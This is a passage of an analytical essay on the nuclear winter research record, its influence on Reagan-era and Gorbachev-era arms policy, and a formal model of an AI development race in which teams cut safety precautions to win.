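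On this view, extinction is a smaller loss than the earlier calculations implied. If the free future is worth only 20 and the permanent tyranny is still worth −10, a 10% chance of permanence makes the rival's victory worth 17, which is 15% less than 20. Enmity rises from 0.11 to 0.15, and it reaches 1 when the chance of permanence is about 67%, rather than 91%. A person who expects little from the free future has more reason to risk extinction to stop the rival from winning.

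Pessimism about the free future can also lower enmity, because someone who thinks free societies will settle on badly mistaken values may see less difference between their future and the rival's. If the free future is worth 20 and the rival's permanent rule is worth 10, a 10% chance of permanence gives an enmity of only 0.05. The effect of pessimism depends on how much worse the rival's future would be relative to the value of survival.

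### When one's own side becomes the tyrant

The calculations so far assume that one's own side would use its victory well. Caplan worried most about a democratic government that becomes totalitarian and has no free countries left beside it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept as reasonable the fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could support lasting totalitarian rule. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat such misuse as a separate catastrophic risk, because a group or even one person who gained control of obedient AGI might use it to dominate the world.

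Suppose one's own victory has a 5% chance of ending in a permanent tyranny worth −10. That victory is then worth 94.5 instead of 100. The rival's victory, with its 10% chance of tyranny, is still worth 89, which is about 6% less, so enmity falls from 0.11 to about 0.06. An official who thinks the accident risk is 8% and the rival's project is safe would have gone ahead at 0.11 but should yield at 0.06. If both sides are equally likely to become permanent tyrants, enmity is zero and there is no reason to run any extra risk.

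Racing could make tyranny at home more likely. Caplan thought the danger of totalitarianism grows whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can save the world from a grave threat. The belief that a rival must be kept from permanent victory is of this kind. A government that acted on it might put its AI programme under secret, central control, which a later leader could misuse.

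Caplan's warning also applies to attempts to stop a race by agreement. He feared that exaggerated predictions of doom would be used to justify a world government, which might then become the greater threat. An agreement need not create a world government, but one that gave a single authority control over all advanced AI would carry some of the same risk. Caplan accepted that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

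A leader may ignore the risk of tyranny at home, or even see it as a benefit, because the leader might be the one who rules. Ruth and Karl have no such excuse for ignoring it, and they can investigate this risk more easily than the rival's intentions. They can find out who in their own government could give the AI systems orders, and whether anyone else could cancel those orders.

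## What nuclear winter studies found, 1983 to 2026

When Mao said in 1957 that half of mankind would survive a nuclear war, nobody had calculated how smoke from burning cities might affect the survivors' harvests. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks first studied the smoke in 1982 and concluded that it could dim sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere and damage farming there. They did not estimate how far temperatures would fall.

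### From burning cities to failed harvests

The effect would depend first on what the bombs hit. A missile silo in open country has little around it to burn, whereas cities, ports and refineries are full of wood, plastics, asphalt and oil. *Climate and Smoke* (1990), by Turco, Toon and colleagues, estimated that a 400-kiloton bomb exploding in the air could burn 300 to 500 square kilometres. The flash starts fires, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings and fuel tanks. The blast can also blow flames out or smother them with rubble.

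The fires turn part of the fuel into soot, which strongly absorbs sunlight. Wood yields roughly 1% of its weight as soot, and oil and plastics yield several times as much. Hot air carries the soot upwards, and moisture condensing in the plume washes some of it out as black rain. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes most of the remaining smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so smoke can stay there for years. Soot is most likely to get that high from a firestorm, a mass fire in which winds from all sides feed one central column of rising air. Sunlight then heats the soot and the air around it, which lifts the soot higher.

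Winds would spread the smoke around the hemisphere within a week or two. The land would cool quickly and the oceans more slowly, and less rain would fall. Crops would fail because of the cold, the dry weather and the lack of light.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how farming and society would respond. Errors also build up from one step of the calculation to the next. Turco and colleagues estimated that the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries held between 6,740 and 13,480 million tonnes of fuel, that 25% to 75% of it would burn, and that rain would quickly remove 10% to 25% of the soot. Taking the worst value in each range gives about seven times as much soot as taking the best. This leaves out the soot yield of wood, which they thought could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%.

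### The 1983 study and its critics

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983. They adapted models of volcanic eruptions to simulate wars of between 100 and 10,000 megatons. Their main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the simulation, land temperatures fell to about −20°C after a month and stayed below normal for 300 days, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review from a Johns Hopkins University laboratory (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024). In many of the other large wars, daylight dropped to a few per cent of normal. Even the 100-megaton war caused months of freezing weather, because all the bombs fell on cities.

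TTAPS described their results as imprecise. Their one-dimensional model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column. They calculated temperatures over land and sea separately, so the model left out the wind that carries the ocean's warmth inland. Critics also objected that the model ignored climate feedbacks and handled the removal of soot by rain too crudely.

The Department of Defense had already asked the National Research Council for an assessment in early 1983. The 18-member committee included Toon, Turco, Birks and a scientist from Los Alamos. In its report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), the committee considered a war of 6,500 megatons, about half of the world's arsenals. It concluded that severe, lasting effects on the climate "could occur", but it would not endorse any figure. Some reviewers of the draft had wanted the committee to say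 only that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee refused, partly because readers might mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation.

Knox, a scientist at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, sent the summary to colleagues, including Edward Teller, who had raised the question of atmospheric ignition in 1942. In his covering memo, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (Knox, 1984), he wrote that he was relieved the report was as good as it was. But he thought the committee had played down the uncertainty about smoke from forest and city fires, which might be larger than the uncertainty about how rain removes the smoke.

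Newer models divided the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, so they could simulate winds carrying ocean warmth over the land. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the civilian National Center for Atmospheric Research, used such a model and argued in Foreign Affairs in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder than TTAPS calculated, more like autumn than winter. They still thought it dangerous, because a modest drop in temperature during the growing season can ruin a harvest.

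The five TTAPS scientists reviewed the evidence again in *Climate and Smoke*. They now expected a full-scale war in midsummer to cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C, compared with the 10 to 25°C they had projected for land in 1983. The results were similar although the inputs had changed substantially. Estimates of the quantity of some fuels had fallen to a half or a third of the earliest ones, while the estimated average soot yield had risen five- or sixfold. TTAPS had also halved their estimate of how much soot rain would remove immediately. They acknowledged that these changes largely offset one another. The similar result is therefore weaker support for the original calculation than it appears.

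### India and Pakistan

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War. It revived in 2007, when Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and their colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan exploded a hundred bombs, each about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. They found that the world would cool by 1.25°C on average for several years and that rain and snow would decrease by 10%. This would be much milder than a nuclear winter, but Robock's group thought it would be larger than any climate change in recorded history.

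The same group also modelled a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by 7 to 8°C, and in 2019 the group got consistent results from a different climate model. This agreement supports the steps from soot to cooling, but it does not test how much soot a war would produce, because both calculations began with an assumed amount.

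In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the same India–Pakistan war as Michael Mills and colleagues, using the same climate model. Mills's group had found a cooling of 1.1°C in the first year that grew to 1.6°C after five years. Reisner's group found only modest effects in the first few years and no nuclear winter in any simulation. The results differed because the Los Alamos fire had less fuel and did not become a firestorm, so much less soot rose high enough to last. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that this fire was not typical of those a nuclear attack would start in a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city.

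A third group, at Livermore, modelled the same war in 2020. According to Scouras and colleagues, it found a larger climate effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter-lasting one than Mills had. It also tested how the amount of fuel affects how high the smoke rises, the point on which the other two groups had differed.

In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues extended the chain to food by using climate model results in models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The first figure assumes a much larger war than the one modelled in 2007. Both figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, so anyone who accepts the Los Alamos account of the fires has reason to expect far fewer deaths. They also depend on choices that climate models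 can't predict, such as whether governments stop exporting food and whether farmers give grain to people instead of livestock. The Ukrainian news article *Огненные бури, черный дождь и голод* (Фокус, 2026) gave the higher figure without these conditions.

### Weapons laboratories and universities

Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists have divided according to their employers. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, have generally doubted them. Sagan, who was among those who found severe effects, campaigned for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and some opponents dismissed his science for that reason.

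Scientists' employers explain their results less well than Ross suggests. Scouras and colleagues list studies led by Michael MacCracken of Livermore and Robert Malone of Los Alamos, both weapons laboratories, among those that supported the early predictions in the 1980s. Thompson and Schneider, who found milder effects, worked at a civilian centre. In 2020, one of the two weapons laboratories contradicted the other. A scientist's employer is a reason to check a result carefully, but it isn't evidence of how much fuel a city contains or whether its fires would merge into a firestorm.

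### Where the science stands in 2026

The National Academies' report of June 2025 was the first official American reassessment in decades. Congress had ordered it, and the committee reviewed existing research but did no modelling. It did not estimate how much the climate would cool, but it proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals. Some had also assumed that countries would use every weapon they had, but the committee thought they would more likely use about half.

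Much of the report concerns the fires. Large city fires of the past may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed. Scientists don't know how rubble would burn after an attack or whether firefighters could still work, and they know little about how much smoke rain would remove. The committee recommended that different groups run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results at each step, as climate scientists already do for global warming. This could show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from assumptions about cities. Researchers would still need to survey real cities to check their assumptions about fuel.

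The United Nations has begun its first study of the subject since 1988. The General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists in December 2024, and its report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page of the UN disarmament office (UNODA). *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, published in November 2026 by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, describes the panel's work as still in progress.

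### Was there ever an agreed estimate?

By the late 1980s, most scientists who had studied the question agreed that a large nuclear war could seriously disrupt the climate. Turco and colleagues cite reviews by the American academy, an international council of scientific unions, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations, which all concluded that the environmental effects could threaten most of the human population. According to Ross, even Teller, a fierce opponent of Sagan, did not directly deny that cooling might follow a war, but argued that the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know. Ross finds similar agreement in the recent literature that the world would cool substantially if a large amount of soot reached the upper atmosphere. Studies still conflict on whether that much soot would get there.

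Scientists never agreed on the size of the effect. The National Research Council declined to endorse a figure in 1985, and the National Academies gave none forty years later. SCOPE, a scientific committee on environmental problems, deliberately took a "middle ground" between the mildest and the worst assumptions in its 1985 international review. That was a sensible way to choose a case to study, but a middle value is not necessarily the most likely. In October 2026, the notice for a lecture by Toon, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), stated that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to the population of the Earth.

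The studies also disagreed on how many warheads would cause a nuclear winter. Sagan (1983) put the threshold somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads and wanted to cut the world's arsenals below it, to a small percentage of their size. The number depends heavily on the targets. Turco and colleagues calculated that about 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each, with roughly 1% of the arsenals' explosive power, could ignite up to half of the available urban fuel if aimed at city centres, but would burn far less if they fell on remote missile silos. The National Academies committee did not link any of its four scenarios to a particular outcome.

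Leaders who think nuclear winter is only possible still have a reason to accept less risk of war. Suppose they count a rival's victory as a loss of 30, a nuclear war without a nuclear winter as a loss of 100, and a war with one as a loss of 1,000. If they think nuclear winter is impossible, their enmity (the loss from a rival's victory divided by the expected loss from war) is 0.30. If they think a war has a 10% chance of causing one, the expected loss from war rises to 190 and enmity falls to about 0.16. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is 550 and enmity is about 0.05. If yielding carries no risk of war, a leader who gives nuclear winter a 10% chance will accept about three times as much risk of war as one who gives it a 50% chance, even though they share the same values and expect the same conduct from the rival.

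## Whether nuclear winter research changed policy in Washington and Moscow

In 1983 scientists published the first nuclear winter calculations, which gave governments a new reason to fear nuclear war. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed two treaties that cut their arsenals. Historians disagree about whether the research contributed to those treaties.

### What influence would look like

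Leaders of both countries had long said that nuclear war would be a disaster, so their speeches are weak evidence that the research influenced them. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially if officials gave the climate findings as their reason for choosing one policy over another. If the research did change policy, military planners might have bought fewer weapons, or changed their targets to avoid refineries and city centres, which would produce the most soot. Negotiators might have based a treaty limit on the number of warheads that scientists thought would trigger a nuclear winter.

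A policy that predates the research cannot have been a response to it, and a later policy may have had other causes. A lack of evidence is harder to interpret, because the research could have made a leader more eager to sign a treaty without changing the treaty's terms. That effect would have left few traces outside private records.

### Sagan's proposal and the hearings in Congress

Carl Sagan thought that between 500 and 2,000 warheads could trigger a nuclear winter, and he wanted the world's arsenals to fall below that threshold. Robert McNamara, a former secretary of defense, said on television in November 1983 that the two superpowers had 40,000 warheads, in a clip later used in a Retro Report documentary. Sagan was therefore asking for a cut of at least 95%. The small arsenals that remained would limit the damage if deterrence failed. According to Rueter and Kalil's *Nuclear Strategy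 and Nuclear Winter* (1991), Sagan and Richard Turco later wrote that governments should move quickly to abolish nuclear weapons if research put the threshold at about 100 warheads for each side.

Cuts that deep make cheating more dangerous. A few hundred hidden warheads hardly matter when each side has 20,000, but they could be decisive when each has 500. Someone could accept Sagan's science and still reject his proposal because they did not trust the Soviet government or the inspectors.

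Two months before the paper appeared in *Science*, Sagan announced the findings in Parade, a Sunday magazine that went to more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Congressional committees held hearings in July and September 1984, and both Sagan and his opponent Edward Teller testified to Congress. Congress also ordered the Defense Department to report by March 1985 on what the findings meant for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence. When the report came out, Representative Timothy Wirth said the United States should build fewer weapons, not more. The US House of Representatives (1985) examined the report at a hearing on 14 March, where Sagan and Richard Perle of the Defense Department were among the witnesses. One concern at the hearing was that the department had requested only $2.5 million for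 nuclear winter research.

### The Defense Department's report of 1985

In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger (1985) accepted that smoke from a major war could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere. He said that his department could not predict how much, and he quoted advisers who could not rule out either months of freezing weather or no long-term effect at all. He concluded that the findings only strengthened the need to prevent nuclear war. American policy already tried to do this through deterrence, arms control and missile defence research, all of which he considered fundamentally sound.

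Weinberger strongly rejected the argument that the United States could relax because fear of a nuclear winter would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. He thought Americans could not be confident that Soviet leaders expected severe climatic effects from every attack they might consider, or know how that expectation would influence them in a crisis. His argument would hold even if American scientists had been certain of a nuclear winter, because the prospect would not deter Soviet leaders who did not expect one.

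Sagan and Weinberger agreed that a nuclear war might be much worse than people had thought, but they disagreed about which policy made one less likely. Suppose an official thinks the chance of war is 2% with a strong deterrent and 5% with a weaker one, while a critic thinks the reverse. If war counts as a loss of 100, each thinks the other's policy adds an expected loss of 3. If nuclear winter raises the loss to 1,000, that added loss grows to 30. Accepting the finding therefore gives both of them a stronger reason to insist on the policy they already preferred.

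Weinberger argued that existing policy was reducing the danger to the climate. Over roughly twenty years, the United States had cut its number of warheads by about 30% and their total explosive power by nearly three quarters, partly because more accurate weapons could be smaller. He acknowledged that these policies began before anyone was investigating the climatic effects, so the research could not have prompted them. He also mentioned possible changes, such as weapons that penetrate the ground before exploding, or explosions at lower heights, which might burn a smaller area but produce more fallout. He wrote that the department did not yet know enough to choose among them, and the civil defence agency saw no reason to change its plans.

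Other researchers inside and around the government also studied nuclear winter and its implications for policy. A 1983 internal study at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that a full-scale war could cool continental land by up to 30°C (Portside, 2024). The National Security Archive's *Weekend read documents from the origin of nuclear winter theory* (2022) describes a collection that includes this study and many other government and contractor reports from the 1980s. At RAND, which advises the American military, Gertler (1985) argued in *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* that the possibility of nuclear winter would radically affect targeting and deterrence theory. A study for the Pentagon raised similar questions about targets and civil defence that September, but it did not represent official policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a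 Nuclear Winter*.

These documents show that officials and their advisers studied nuclear winter, but not that the research determined any policy. Rueter and Kalil wrote in 1991 that the Pentagon had not adopted the changes analysts had proposed, and that it still wanted large warheads and still planned to attack cities. Weinberger had assured Congress that American strategy did not target the Soviet population. These statements could both be true, because cities contain factories, railways and military headquarters. The resulting fires would produce the same smoke whether or not the population was the target.

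### How the finding came to support missile defence

In an interview on 11 February 1985, a reporter asked President Reagan whether his planned missile defence would protect cities or only missile sites. Reagan replied that he wanted to stop all or most of the weapons from reaching any target (Reagan Library, 1985). He explained that, according to many reputable scientists, a nuclear war might have no winner because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He compared the effect to that of nineteenth-century volcanic eruptions that had brought snow in July, and then mentioned nuclear winter by name.

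Reagan launched the missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983, seven months before Sagan's article in Parade, so nuclear winter research can't have been his original reason for it. He used the findings as a new argument for a policy he already supported. He also said in the interview that he would continue missile defence research even if Moscow agreed to the deep cuts in offensive weapons he had proposed.

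Weinberger wrote that even a single layer of missile defence might protect the climate more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. The argument was reasonable, because a warhead destroyed in flight starts no fires on the ground. A system that stopped half of all warheads would do more than the one-third cut in missile warheads that Reagan had proposed, provided neither side built more weapons to overcome it. Weinberger also expected defences to make missiles less valuable and cuts easier to negotiate. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had greatly enlarged its arsenal after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, even though the United States was fully exposed to attack.

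But a missile defence would have to be extremely good to prevent a nuclear winter. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and the defence stopped 90%, the remaining 1,000 would still be within the range that Sagan thought could trigger one. An American shield also wouldn't stop American warheads from exploding over Soviet cities, and the smoke from those cities would spread over the United States. Reagan partly answered this by saying he was willing to negotiate shared control of the system before deploying it. According to Smithsonian magazine, Teller, a leading supporter of missile defence, took the nuclear winter study personally because he saw that it threatened the programme.

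Rueter and Kalil found the same pattern in the wider debate. Hawks used nuclear winter to argue for missile defence, newer weapons and plans for limited nuclear strikes, while doves used it to argue for arms control or disarmament. They also described a third group, the "pragmatic Center", whose thinking was more flexible.

### The theory in the Soviet Union

Soviet scientists took part in the research from 1983. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov simulated the climate after a nuclear war with a model of the whole atmosphere. Weinberger dismissed their work because the model was an obsolete American one and the smoke estimates came from Western studies. That was a fair reason not to call the work independent confirmation, but the research could still have influenced Soviet leaders, who may have trusted a result more because Soviet scientists had obtained it.

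Aleksandrov knew several American researchers, and Michael MacCracken of Livermore once invited him home for brunch. MacCracken's local newspaper reported a "secret talk", according to the Pulitzer Center. On 31 March 1985 Aleksandrov spoke about nuclear winter at a meeting in Córdoba, Spain, and then disappeared in Madrid. That same month, Weinberger wrote that all the nuclear powers should reach a shared understanding of the science. In 1986 the Reagan administration sought new restrictions on Soviet access to American supercomputers, which Soviet scientists needed for nuclear winter research.

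Weinberger thought Soviet officials saw nuclear winter only as an opportunity for propaganda. He complained that Soviet reports turned worst-case assumptions into claims that any use of nuclear weapons would end the human race, and that Soviet scientists admitted the exaggeration in private. He had a stake in the question, because Moscow was using the theory to argue against his department's weapons. American intelligence analysts had been more cautious three months earlier. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) reproduces their assessment, which drew partly on interviews with a scientist who had defected. The analysts had Soviet leaders' public statements about nuclear winter but did not know what the leaders privately believed.

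The Soviet government did not let its citizens use the theory in the same way. Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace organisation called the Moscow Trust Group, held demonstrations to publicise nuclear winter as a threat to both blocs. He was tried for "aggravated hooliganism", according to Knoblauch (2014), in *H-Diplo Article Review*. He was still in prison when International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which had Soviet and American leaders, received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who later praised the research, had been in power since that March. The authorities suppressed independent protest on many subjects, so Brodsky's treatment is weak evidence about whether they believed the science.

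### Gorbachev's recollection

The most direct evidence that the research influenced a leader is Gorbachev's own account in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000). He said that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality", to act.

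Gorbachev was well placed to know what had influenced him, and scientists had access to him. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged an international scientists' conference in Moscow in July 1986, and Gorbachev attended a session. But Velikhov organised it to show Soviet leaders that the world had noticed their suspension of nuclear tests. The conference shows that Gorbachev met scientists who opposed the arms race, but not that nuclear winter persuaded him.

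There are also reasons to be careful with the interview. Gorbachev gave it nine years after he left office, when he headed an international environmental organisation, and he was answering a question that linked nuclear weapons to the environment, so it was natural for him to emphasise an environmental reason for disarmament. It was also more flattering to remember acting from honour and morality than from a shortage of money. His phrase "a great stimulus" could mean anything from a decisive reason to a welcome supporting argument, and he did not name a decision he would otherwise have made differently.

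A statement Gorbachev made in office would be better evidence than his later account. Smithsonian magazine writes that he told Reagan at a 1988 meeting that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. If the official record of the meeting confirms this, his later account was not just hindsight, but praising a famous American scientist to an American president was also good diplomacy. Minutes showing that he used nuclear winter to persuade reluctant generals or party colleagues would be much stronger evidence, because he would have needed an argument he expected to work.

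### Badash, Rubinson and the arms treaties

The historian Lawrence Badash concluded in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* that nuclear winter was plausible but had little effect on policy. He had argued earlier that the Reagan administration took up the theory to promote deterrence and missile defence. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, objected that historians had been too quick to dismiss the theory, because it had influenced the American debate and drawn a response in the Soviet Union. In Knoblauch's summary of Rubinson's argument, Congress largely ignored the theory, but some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened.

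The two historians partly address different questions. Badash asks whether governments changed their policies, while much of Rubinson's evidence concerns scientists and dissidents who used the theory to challenge their governments. Brodsky's case supports Rubinson's account of protest without contradicting Badash's account of policy. Rubinson quotes the Salon interview as evidence of Gorbachev's motives, so his conclusion doesn't independently confirm Gorbachev's recollection.

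The terms of the treaties support Badash's view. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Reagan had proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles in this group in 1981, before anyone had calculated the effects of smoke. The 1991 START treaty limited long-range weapons to levels far above Sagan's threshold.

| Limit or proposal | Number of warheads |
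|---|---|
| Sagan's threshold, for the whole world | 500 to 2,000 |
| Reagan's 1982 proposal, missile warheads on both sides | 10,000 |
| 1991 treaty, missile warheads on both sides | 9,800 |
| 1991 treaty, all long-range warheads on both sides | 12,000 |

The treaty's limit on missile warheads was almost the same as the one Reagan had proposed nine years earlier. Its overall limit was six times the top of Sagan's range, and that limit undercounted many bomber weapons and excluded short-range weapons. In November 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Vows Cut in Strategic Arms*, Reagan was seeking a 50% cut in strategic arms, but even that was much smaller than the cut Sagan wanted.

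Washington had proposed much of this before 1983, so the research could have mattered most by making Moscow more willing to agree. After the findings appeared, Yuri Andropov's negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, and Konstantin Chernenko made no comparable concessions before he died in March 1985. Soviet policy changed only under Gorbachev, so the research was not sufficient by itself. It may still have encouraged Gorbachev, who was already looking for a way out of the arms race.

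The weak Soviet economy gave Gorbachev a strong reason to spend less on weapons, but it had been weak under his predecessors too. His arrival explains the timing better, although it leaves open why he wanted to change course. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 came too late to explain his first steps, because he had suspended nuclear tests in August 1985 and proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986. The accident may have made him more willing to compromise later. In the Salon interview he mentioned Chernobyl among the experiences that formed his view of nature, but did not connect it with disarmament.

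Gorbachev's conduct has more than one possible explanation. A Soviet leader's enmity halves if learning about nuclear winter makes him think war would be twice as bad. It also halves if his view of war stays the same but he decides an American victory would be only half as bad. Either change would make him more willing to compromise. Gorbachev did come to see the West as less threatening, so his concessions alone cannot show how much he feared nuclear winter. Badash's conclusion is well supported for Washington, but for Moscow the available evidence only makes it plausible that the research had some influence and doesn't show that it changed a particular decision.

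### A survey experiment in 2023

Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, tested how the findings affected ordinary people. He surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through an online polling company. Half of those in each country answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for a minute at two graphics based on the 2022 famine estimates by Lili Xia and colleagues. The other half saw no graphics.

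All participants then read two invented news reports in which Ukraine fires 40 missiles into Russia. Russia replies by exploding three nuclear weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over largely rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants said how strongly they would support different responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia, sanctions and more military aid to Ukraine.

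| Group | Support for a nuclear strike without the graphics | Support after seeing the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| All British participants | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| All American participants | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| British Conservative voters | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) |
| American Democratic voters | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) |

Ingram calls all his results statistically significant at the 95% level, but a standard test does not support that for either country alone. If the graphics had no effect, a difference at least as large as the American one would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and one at least as large as the British about 15%. With both countries combined, support fell from 21.0% to 17.7%, a difference that would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The entire American fall came from Democrats. Among the other American participants,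 62 supported a strike without the graphics and 65 after seeing them.

It is also uncertain which part of the experiment had the effect. Before seeing the graphics, participants in the informed group estimated how many people would die from explosions, radiation and starvation in a war between the United States and Russia. Thinking about those deaths may have made some of them less willing to retaliate, even if they learned nothing about the climate. Ingram wrote the report alone, and ScienceAlert (2023) noted that it had not been peer reviewed.

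About four in five participants did not support a nuclear strike even without seeing the nuclear winter graphics, so the graphics could reduce support only among the rest. They changed the answers of roughly 3 people in 100. The bombs in the story were too few to cause a nuclear winter, so the graphics were relevant only to people who thought retaliation might lead to a much larger war. Anyone who expected a limited strike to stop the fighting could believe the graphics and still support the strike. Participants answered within minutes of seeing the graphics, and the survey did not test whether the effect would last until a real crisis.

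## The first formal model of an AI race: enmity and information

The officials Ruth and Karl got the accident risk from a technical report and decided only whether to go ahead. A team that builds a dangerous technology can also partly choose the risk, because it decides how much effort to put into precautions. If it puts in less, it is more likely to finish first but also more likely to cause a catastrophe.

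Armstrong and colleagues built their model of an AI race around this choice. They released it as a technical report in 2013 and published it in *AI & Society* in 2016. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first formal account of how competition can erode safety in AI development. Teams in the model take more risks when they fear each other's victory more. Surprisingly, they may also take more risks when they know more about who is ahead.

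### How the race works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are independent of one another, and every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, is equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

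The winner's AI either succeeds, with probability s, or causes a catastrophe, so the winner's accident risk, r, is 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome. Teams value the outcomes as Ruth and Karl did, so another team's success is worth 1 − e. All teams have the same enmity, which lies between 0 and 1.

Taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 3, capability can separate two teams by up to three points, while dropping every precaution gains a team only one. If μ is 0.1, capability hardly matters and the most reckless team nearly always wins. The race becomes safer as μ rises, whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage, although they think μ depends mostly on the technology.

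They look for the Nash equilibrium, which real teams might reach gradually, with each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time. An organisation may know what staff and money it has without knowing how hard AI is to build or which approach will work.

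Since all the teams have the same information, they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε, which turns a loss into a win with probability ε/μ. This probability is the same for any number of teams. With more teams, each is less likely to be near the front but more likely to have a close rival if it is, and the two effects cancel.

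When the cut turns a loss into a win, the team gets s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, because a catastrophe is then more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes full precautions. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

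### When each team knows its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, but not the others' can judge how likely it is to win. A weak team cuts its precautions heavily because it seldom wins, and so seldom suffers from the cuts. Slightly stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead, and so on up the range of capability.

With two teams, suppose safety rises in proportion to capability, so that s = kx for some number k. Scores then rise by only 1 − k for each extra unit of capability, and a cut of ε is enough to overtake rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. The chance of meeting such a rival is ε/((1 − k)μ), and winning instead of losing is worth e × kx. The cost is ε multiplied by x/μ, the chance that the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives k = 1/(e + 1). For n teams the rule is

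s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to the point where s reaches 1. The most capable team always wins, because scores still rise with capability.

### When every team knows every capability

If capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on its gap over the second team, written Δ. The second team, the follower, can overtake only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is content to lose as long as

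s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

Ruth and Karl made the same comparison between going ahead and yielding, but here the follower's accident risk depends on how far it must cut its precautions to win. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from overtaking, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap Δ is at least e.

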